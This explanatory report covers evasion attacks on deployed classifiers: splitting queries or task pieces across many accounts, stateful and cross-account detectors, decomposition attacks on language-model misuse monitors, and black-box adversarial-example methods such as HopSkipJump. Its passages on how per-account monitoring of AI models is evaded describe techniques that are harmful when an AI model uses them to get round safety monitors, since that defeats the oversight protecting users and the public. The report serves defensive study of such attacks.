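# Evasion attacks spread across many accounts, and how they are detected

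## What does it mean to split an evasion attack across many accounts?

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without altering the model. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until it reaches the inbox. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces early instances to 1988, and to 2004, when researchers demonstrated such inputs against simple spam filters.

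The attacker usually cannot predict which rewording will work, and so has to try many. If every try comes from one account, the service has a record of hundreds of near-identical messages, most of them blocked, and can close the account. Using a different account for each try leaves only one message in each account's record, and nothing in it looks unusual.

### Scores, thresholds and accounts

The attacks in this report target online services that run a classifier on what users send from their accounts. The classifier may look for spam, forbidden images or, on a chatbot, harmful prompts. In the technical literature, these inputs are called queries.

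Most classifiers of this sort produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the service chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

The running example is a spam filter that scores each message from 0 to 1, where 1 means near-certain spam, and blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. A blocked message is a flagged query, meaning the classifier has put it in the forbidden class, rightly or wrongly.

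Lowering a detector's threshold stops more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. The share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags is its false positive rate, and even a small rate produces many wrong flags when harmless items vastly outnumber the rest. Google's page mentions the case where only 0.01% of emails are spam. At that rate, 100,000 messages would include 10 spam messages, and a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would block about 1,000 legitimate messages to catch those 10.

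The service can act on the query or on the account behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of language models, describes both. A fast classifier picks out content that touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk, and a second model reads that content and blocks high-risk responses. Separately, accounts that reach set risk thresholds may go to a deeper review, which ends in suspension or a ban in the more worrying cases. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures count accounts, and one person can hold several.

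### Evasion, and how it differs from poisoning

The change that the attacker makes to the input is the perturbation. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of a successful one. Let x be an ordinary input, x′ the altered version, f the classifier's verdict and d some measure of distance. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

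d(x, x′) < ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′).

The limit ε has to be small enough that the true answer stays the same. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a slightly reworded advertisement still sells the same pills. Somewhere between x and x′ the attacker has crossed the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the verdict switches. For the example filter, the boundary consists of all messages that score exactly 0.5. (Why a small change is often enough to cross it is the subject of the next section.)

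Poisoning is a different attack from evasion, although spammers have used both. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes the two by when the attacker acts. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model directly, to change what the classifier learns. Evasion happens after deployment and changes only the inputs. Suppose a spammer fills junk mail with ordinary words, and recipients mark it as spam. A filter that learns from their reports may start to treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. This is poisoning, because the filter now scores every user's mail differently. An evasion attack would not change the score the filter gives to any earlier message.

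Evasion is harder to distinguish from poisoning when a filter keeps retraining on its own traffic, because evasive messages then become training data. Someone with many accounts could also poison such a filter by, for instance, reporting spam as legitimate. The attacks considered here do not change the classifier.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has full knowledge of a model, including its parameters, can compute an effective perturbation on their own hardware. The service never receives the trial inputs, so the attacker has no need to split them across accounts, and the service has nothing to detect until the final adversarial input arrives. Splitting matters under black-box access, where the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but doesn't know the parameters.

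Outputs vary in how much they reveal. NIST separates attacks that use the model's confidence scores from attacks that use only the final label. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only the label, which they consider the most realistic case. An email user, for example, can check whether a message went to the spam folder but cannot see its score. The service has the score, and this difference matters in the example below.

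Splitting is a tactic for query-based attacks, which search for an adversarial example by using the answers to many trial inputs. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, say such a search takes between a thousand and a million queries. NIST's more recent figure is typically under 1,000 for the most efficient methods. Either number would stand out in one account's history. Other black-box attacks don't need many queries. An attacker can train a substitute model, find an adversarial example for it offline and hope that the example also fools the target. Chen and colleagues state that a defence which watches the stream of queries cannot detect an attack that makes none.

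### Forty accounts

Now suppose that an attacker has a spam message and forty accounts, and that each account sends one slightly different version. The first version scores 0.87, the second 0.86, and so on down by 0.01 each time. The thirty-eighth scores 0.50 and the filter blocks it, as it blocked all the earlier ones. The thirty-ninth scores 0.49 and gets through. So does the fortieth, at 0.48. (Real searches are less tidy, and the scores go up as well as down.)

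If all forty versions had come from one account, its history would show thirty-eight blocked near-copies of the same message, with scores falling towards the threshold. When the versions are spread across forty accounts, thirty-eight accounts have one blocked message each, and the two whose messages got through have clean histories.

If the service closed every account after a single blocked message, it would close thirty-eight of the attacker's accounts but miss the two that succeeded. It would also close many honest users' accounts. On a day with 100,000 harmless messages, each from a different user, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would block about 1,000 of them.

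Accounts that one party controls and presents as separate users are called Sybil accounts. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which described how one party can forge many identities in a peer-to-peer network. These networks copy data or computations to several machines to limit the damage any one hostile machine can do, but this protection fails if one machine poses as several. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such forgery is always possible under realistic conditions. A web service issues its own accounts, so it can make each additional one harder to get by requiring a phone number or payment card, though this does not guarantee one account per person.

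An attacker can use extra accounts in two ways. One is to replace accounts that the service cancels. In the setting that Chen and colleagues study, the service cancels an account as soon as it detects an attack in progress, and the attacker opens another and continues. They therefore measure their defence by the number of detections before the attack succeeds, since the attacker loses an account with each one. Li and colleagues describe the same kind of attacker and add that partial progress is easy to transfer, so the attacker can resume the search after a ban. Each account still sends a run of similar queries before it closes, which a detector can use.

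The other way is dilution, and the forty accounts use only dilution. No account sends enough queries for a detector of that kind to act on, so the service may never ban any of them. An attacker can also combine the two methods by sending a few queries per account and replacing any accounts the service closes.

### What the detector remembers

Whether splitting an attack across accounts works depends on which queries the service stores and compares. A stateless detector evaluates each query on its own, while a stateful detector also uses earlier queries. Chen and colleagues proposed stateful detection because attempts to recognise individual adversarial inputs had worked poorly, and because the search for such an input produces a conspicuous pattern of queries. Their detector saves each user's queries for a limited time. It measures the average distance between each new query and the most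 similar saved ones, and treats the new query as part of an attack if that distance is too small.

In that form, the detector works per account, so it has no earlier messages to compare when an account has sent only one. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the original scheme, which an adversary with several accounts can bypass. Boundary Detection, another defence the paper reviews, has the same weakness. It looks for accounts that send many queries close to the decision boundary. In the example, the last few versions lie very close to the boundary, but each comes from a different account, so no account's count rises above one.

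A cross-account detector compares a new query with queries from all users. The table shows the information each type of detector has when the fortieth message arrives.

| Detector | Earlier messages it can use | What the comparison yields |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | None | A score of 0.48, below the threshold |
| Per-account | Those from account 40, of which there are none | Nothing |
| Cross-account | Those from all accounts, including the other thirty-nine | Thirty-nine near-copies, with scores falling from 0.87 to 0.49 |

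The last row doesn't prove that one party sent the queries, because forty strangers who forward the same joke also produce forty near-copies. The 2026 paper similarly notes that successive stills from a security camera are all alike, and a detector that relies on similarity may treat them as an attack. The steady fall in the scores is harder to explain innocently. Still, the service only has linkage, meaning evidence that the queries belong to the same party, and that evidence may be weak.

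A query to a language model normally includes the conversation so far, so a stateless detector can read every earlier turn of that conversation. It cannot read other conversations, even those from the same user. Developers have started to monitor across conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a safeguard that combines safety signals from multiple conversations, which makes it stateful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes monitoring beyond single prompts and individual accounts to find more sophisticated patterns of attack.

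### Three things an attacker can spread

"Splitting an attack" can mean dividing the trial queries of a search, successive edits of one input, or the parts of a larger task among many accounts.

Trial queries serve only to gather information. Chen and colleagues explain that an attacker who sees only labels has to sample points around the current candidate to work out which way the decision boundary lies. If the forty messages were trial queries, each would differ from the same original in a different place, and their scores would scatter around a common value.

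Successive edits instead form a chain, in which each version starts from the one before and moves a little closer to passing, as in the example with falling scores. Most query-based attacks alternate between sampling and successive edits. Both methods send the service many near-copies from accounts that appear unrelated, and both are evasion in the strict sense, so the following sections mostly treat them together.

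*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as one that splits a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter. In the version that *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) examines, the attacker reassembles the answers outside the model. This is not strictly evasion, because the attacker perturbs nothing. The classifier also makes no mistake about any single piece, since each one does look harmless. Forty accounts used this way might send forty different questions that all score 0.1.

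Decomposition defeats per-account detection in the same way, because no single account's history contains the evidence. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured the effect with AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in many steps) working on hard cybersecurity exercises. Their standard monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1. At modest false positive rates, it caught essentially every attack whose parts stayed within one transcript, but about 20% of attacks whose parts ran in separate contexts, which stood in for separate user accounts.

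Researchers have tried to catch these attacks with a cross-account detector, which groups related requests from different users and examines each group as a whole. An earlier attempt had mixed results. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that decomposition could still often get past its own monitor, which looks for clusters of harmful inputs across many separate conversations.

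Split attacks are hard to detect partly because the pieces of a task need not resemble one another, whereas versions of the same spam message must, so a detector that looks for near-copies won't find them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* therefore proposes retrieving earlier queries that share an underlying goal, whatever their wording. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could avoid this by spreading the pieces across accounts, and offers the method as an aid to monitoring and triage rather than a finished defence.

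## Why can a small change to an input fool a classifier?

A classifier combines many pieces of evidence into one score, and most of them have little effect on their own. An attacker who changes enough of them in the right direction can shift the score a lot without changing what the input means to a person. Researchers found this first in spam filters, where the evidence is words, and about ten years later in image classifiers, where it is pixels.

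### The spammer and the filter

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s used a method known as naive Bayes. It gives each word the weight

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

which is positive for words that appear more often in spam and negative for words that appear more often in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch as it is and add a few words with strongly negative weights.

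Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. The spammer pays for each change to a message and earns a fixed amount if the message gets through, so the best move is the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If those changes cost more than the message is worth, the spammer changes nothing. In the simplest version, each added word cost 1 and a delivered message earned 20, which allowed up to 20 extra words. The test data, from a linguistics mailing list, contained 481 spam messages. The naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them unmodified and all 481 after the spammer's changes.

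The defender then updates the filter to account for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, the new filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the old filter had missed before any tampering, and blocked no legitimate mail. These conditions favour the defender, because each side knows the other's costs and the spammer is still trying to evade the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues continued the game with a spammer who kept adapting, it never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer used heavily in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they were useful again.

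Real spammers don't know the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could learn by sending messages to a test account and checking which ones arrived. They studied linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They proved that the number of queries an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, so attacking a filter with a large vocabulary is still feasible.

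The attacker can succeed without learning the whole filter. When the features are words that are either present or absent, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the classification is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. Yet Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm that always finds a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

In practice the attack did better than that. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. Over half the time, the result was within 17% of the optimum, and the worst case was 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never found a starting point, which were 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000. Lowd and Meek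 designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and say that using knowledge of the domain would considerably reduce the number of queries. A spammer who needed 261,000 queries and had forty accounts would have to send more than 6,500 test messages from each.

### Following the gradient

In a linear filter each word has one fixed weight, so the most useful change is the same for every message. In most modern classifiers, the effect of a feature depends on the other features. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, described an attack that works on any classifier whose score varies smoothly with the input. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each feature, how fast the score rises as that feature increases. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, recomputes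 the gradient at the new point, and repeats. In symbols, the attacker looks for the x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where g is the classifier's score, x⁰ the original malicious input, and d_max the largest distance the attacker may move from it. The aim is the lowest score within reach. A score just below the threshold would also pass, but the defender could block it again with a slight adjustment.

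Biggio and colleagues tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files, whose features were counts of keywords in the file's internal structure. The attack could only add keywords, because removing an object can corrupt a PDF. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

Neural networks seemed much harder to fool only because the search stalled after a few steps. Far from the decision boundary, their scores were almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero. Adding a term that drew the search towards regions with many legitimate files allowed it to continue.

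The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in image-recognition networks and introduced the name "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. They found a perturbation that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known network, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

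They also compared these perturbations with random noise. On images of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) made a network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

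Later work mostly fixes the size of the perturbation and asks how much damage it can do:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and y is the true label. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single feature, so no pixel may change by more than ε. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels x + δ as anything other than y. The definition in the previous section instead compares the classifier's outputs for x and x + δ, which is equivalent whenever the classifier labels x correctly.

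### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had thought of them as rare pockets in the input space, and others had attributed them to the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Take a linear score, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and let the attacker change each feature by at most ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises every feature that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

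ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The limit on each feature stays the same however many features there are, but the sum grows with every feature added.

Suppose an image filter multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and blocks the image if the total is above 0. A forbidden image scores 3. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.004 in whichever direction lowers the score, which is about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0004, but all 10,000 together lower it by 4, to −1, and the image gets through. On a scale from 0 to 1, using the standard logistic conversion, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.27.

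If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel out. The table compares the two methods for images of different sizes.

| Pixel values | Shift when every change is in the right direction | Typical shift with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.4 |

The table keeps the weights at 0.1. A real classifier with more inputs may have smaller weights, which would offset part of the growth in both columns. The ratio between the columns would stay the same, and that ratio explains why networks that tolerate heavy noise fail against a much smaller perturbation.

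A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to a given image the gradient of the loss plays the same role. This leads to a one-step attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues called the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

The symbol ∇ₓ denotes the gradient with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. The attack requires a single gradient calculation, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues solved a computationally intensive optimisation problem for each image.

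For a linear classifier, the method gives the worst possible perturbation. One such model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A perturbation with ε = 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified a photograph.

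### Is linearity the whole explanation?

The argument is just arithmetic for a linear classifier, but its extension to deep networks is open to dispute. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed a different one.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the linear explanation held literally, an image x and its adversarial version x′ should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. This counts against the claim that the network behaves linearly all the way from x to x′. The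 attack can still work, because it needs the gradient to point only roughly the right way.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a newer, geometric explanation. It examines the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of cats, for example, vary along only about 20 independent dimensions. The set of images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" extends along about 3,060 of the 3,072, and most images in that set look like noise to a person. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point, so any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat".

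If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 networks. The evidence is a correlation, supported by a mathematical argument about a simplified model in which the sets are ellipsoids. Both this explanation and the older one attribute the problem to the large number of dimensions.

### Why an example built on one model fools another

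Szegedy and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example built on one model also fools another that the attacker never accessed. In one test, examples built on a larger digit-recognition network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the opposite direction. Larger random noise fooled neither network. Examples also transferred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images.

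The linear account offers a reason why perturbations transfer between models. If the direction of a perturbation is what matters, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that fools one model should often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by comparing a deep network's mistakes with those of two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that linearity accounts for a significant share of transfer, though not all of it.

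Attackers exploit transfer by using the substitute models described earlier, also known as surrogates. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 PDF files and evaded the real detectors nearly as often as they did with full knowledge of them. In the main experiment the target detector labelled those files, which would take 100 queries. Results were similar when they used the files' true labels, which requires no queries. Their attacker still knew the target's classifier type and which features it used. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, points out that surrogates also help against classifiers with no usable gradient, such as decision trees.

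Transfer is unreliable, though. An attacker whose examples work 6.6% of the time has to send about fifteen to expect one success, and each failed query may be flagged.

### What is different about text

An attacker can change a pixel by 0.004 but can't add a fraction of a word to a message, even though the gradient may indicate that a small fraction of the word "meeting" would lower the score. Neural networks that process text turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, which gives them a gradient, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any word. Biggio and colleagues handle the general problem by considering only the changes the attacker can make and choosing the one that best matches the direction of the gradient.

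A change of wording is also always visible. The attacker has to preserve the meaning instead, so studies of text replace the limit ε with a cost for each edit. In Lowd and Meek's example, deleting the product's name would have a higher cost for a spammer than deleting most other words.

Spammers can avoid much of this difficulty by adding text, which leaves the original pitch intact. Dalvi and colleagues also tested a stricter version in which the spammer could only replace up to 20 words per message with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. This attack was somewhat less effective against the unprepared filter, which missed 408 of the 481 spam messages, compared with all 481 when the spammer could add any words. But it was more effective against the filter that anticipated the changes, which missed 164 messages, compared with 93. The test counted every synonym equally, whether or not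 it suited the sentence, so some of the altered messages may have read oddly.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far is to train the classifier on adversarial examples. Because fixing one weakness moves the decision boundary and can open up another, the training process has to keep producing new examples against the current version of the model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard formula:

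minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem from above, averaged over the training images. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step method for the inner part. The digit network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. Training on random noise of the same size made almost no difference, with error rates of 86% and 90% for two kinds of noise. The 17.9% is optimistic because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Current practice is to use a stronger inner attack of about ten smaller steps, which makes each round of training take nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

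### Why most other defences failed

Other stateless defences clean up the input before the classifier sees it, average several models, or add a separate detector for suspicious inputs. In each case, the combined system is still a classifier with its own decision boundary. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to search for an input that gets past every part at once. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks, an attack on one of them made the ensemble wrong 87.9% of the time, and an attack on the whole ensemble made it wrong 91.1% of the time.

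Some defences looked much stronger than they were because of gradient masking. The defence makes the score flat or erratic around the input, so the gradient no longer points to the boundary, although the boundary is just as close. The PDF detectors built from neural networks had this property by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies these attacks to voting, includes a test in which the attack could change every pixel by any amount. It could have replaced the whole image, so accuracy should have dropped to zero, but one network still classified 16% of the images correctly. The attack had failed to find perturbations that must exist, so the 16% is not evidence that the network was robust.

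An adaptive attacker can get around gradient masking by choosing a different loss function, using a surrogate model without the defence, or estimating the slope from the defended model's outputs instead of using its gradient. Researchers can also use the estimate to check for masking, because an attack that relies on it should do no better than one that uses the exact gradient, unless something is wrong with the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied this check to a range of models and found masking in one type.

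Many early defences were never tested this way. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, has since become the usual minimum test. Nearly all the published defences that researchers tested with it were less robust than their original papers had reported.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can try every perturbation, so benchmarks report the share that the classifier still gets right under AutoAttack. Salvatore and colleagues note that this is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed.

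*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with models trained in the ordinary way. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Benchmark | Limit ε per pixel | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
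| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training clearly improves robustness, since an ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 0%. But progress on the leaderboard has stopped for now. Bunzel reports that its newest model dates from 2024, so the best results listed in mid-2026 were still from 2024 or earlier. Sources differ on which model leads on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with a robust accuracy of 74%.

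The 75.28% belongs to a model that uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. *MeanSparse* also reports an adaptive attack, designed against the method itself. On a smaller network, this attack reduced accuracy more than a standard one did, although the method still brought a substantial gain. The leading score might therefore drop somewhat under an attack designed for that model.

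More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at around 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

In a small trial, people also scored about 90% on images altered to fool the researchers' best model. The perturbation had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Those images aren't adversarial examples, because the correct answer has changed too. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a classifier would therefore have to give answers that people would consider wrong.

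For an online service, the accuracy that robust models lose on ordinary inputs may matter more than any of this. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The loss applies to all of a service's traffic, most of which is harmless. If the CIFAR-10 results are any guide, an attacker with full knowledge of the robust classifier can still fool it on at least a quarter of images.

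Attackers of online services rarely have that knowledge. Unless they have a surrogate model whose adversarial examples also fool the service, they have to work out which direction to change the input from the service's answers, one query at a time.

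## How can an attacker who sees only verdicts find such a change?

The image filter from the previous section multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and blocks the image if the total is above 0. If the service returned the total, an attacker could work out the weights with 10,001 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel, with that pixel raised slightly. This test fails if the service returns only a verdict, because raising one pixel by 0.004 moves the total by 0.0004, and a forbidden image that scores 3 stays blocked whether that pixel's weight is positive or negative.

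Verdicts become informative at the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker has an altered image that totals exactly 0, so it only just passes. Raising one pixel then gets the image blocked only if that pixel's weight is positive, so each query reveals the sign of one weight. Attacks that see only verdicts therefore send most of their queries near the boundary. They also change many pixels per query, because testing pixel values one at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a standard ImageNet photograph.

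### Estimating the gradient from noisy copies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient with a general optimisation method called natural evolutionary strategies, or NES. The attacker adds a random noise pattern to the current image, subtracts the same pattern from a second copy, and queries both. If the first copy scores higher, the noise pointed at least partly uphill. One pair reveals little, so the attacker averages over many:

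g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here P is the classifier's score, u₁ to uₙ are the noise patterns, and σ sets their strength. The formula weights each pattern by the change in score it produced. The parts of the noise that don't affect the score tend to cancel out, and what remains points roughly along the gradient. The attacker then takes a small step, keeps every pixel within ε of the original, and estimates the gradient again.

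This basic form needs scores, so when the service returns only labels, Ilyas and colleagues make many noisy copies of the candidate image and use the number that still receive the label they want as a substitute for the score. Nearly all copies of a candidate deep inside the wanted class keep the label, while copies of one near the edge often lose it.

Their attacks were targeted, meaning that the classifier had to give one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, is easier. (For a filter with only two verdicts, there is no difference.) With a limit of 0.05 per pixel on an ImageNet classifier, the results were:

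| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last figure is so high partly because each substitute score takes a batch of queries, and each gradient estimate takes a batch of substitute scores. The image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so using 2.7 million queries to attack a single image would have cost about $6,500.

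### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, does without scores altogether. Most earlier attacks started from the original image and pushed it until the classifier made a mistake. This one starts from an image that the classifier already gets "wrong", such as pure random noise, and moves it towards the original. Each round has two moves:

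1. The attacker takes a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original unchanged. If the classifier now gives the original's label, the attacker discards the step and tries another.
2. If the sideways step survives, the attacker takes a small step towards the original, and again keeps it only if the label is still wrong.

The attacker sets the size of these moves by how often they succeed. At close range the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the random sideways steps should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curve, and the attacker shortens them. The steps towards the original also have to shrink as the image gets closer to it, and the search ends when they are almost zero.

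On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the network. But it needed an average of 1.2 million queries, whereas DeepFool, one of the full-access attacks, ran the network 7 times and computed 37 gradients. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries if the change only has to be hard to see.

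Gradient masking doesn't stop an attack that never uses a gradient. Brendel and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with defensive distillation, which masks gradients. The fast gradient sign method failed, but the Boundary Attack succeeded, with perturbations a little over twice as large in squared error as those it needed without distillation.

### Ten queries to find the boundary

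Later attacks replace much of this wandering with binary search. Suppose the attacker has a forbidden image that the filter flags and a harmless one that it doesn't, and blends them pixel by pixel, with 0 being the forbidden image and 1 the harmless one. The verdict switches at 0.3, but the attacker doesn't know that. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends get different verdicts, and repeats.

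| Query | Blend | Verdict | Boundary lies between | Distance from previous query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Not flagged | 0 and 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | Flagged | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Not flagged | 0.25 and 0.375 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | Not flagged | 0.25 and 0.3125 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | Flagged | 0.2813 and 0.3125 | 1/32 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 0.2988 | Flagged | 0.2988 and 0.3008 | 1/512 |
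| 10 | 0.2998 | Flagged | 0.2998 and 0.3008 | 1/1,024 |

Ten queries locate the boundary to one part in 1,024, and ten more would locate it to about one part in a million. Each step is half as long as the one before, so the last few queries are nearly identical images.

The blend at the boundary is not yet a useful adversarial example, because 30% of it is a different picture. The attacker has to find a direction in which the boundary is much closer.

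### HopSkipJump and RayS

HopSkipJump combines binary search with a form of noise averaging that needs only verdicts. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a cycle of three steps:

1. A binary search between the current image and the original finds a point on the boundary.
2. The attacker queries B copies of that point with slight random noise, records φ = +1 for each misclassified copy and −1 for each of the others, and averages the noise patterns with those signs: g ≈ (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ.
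3. The attacker moves in the direction g, away from the boundary into the misclassified region, and halves the length of the move until the resulting image is in fact misclassified. The next binary search starts from there.

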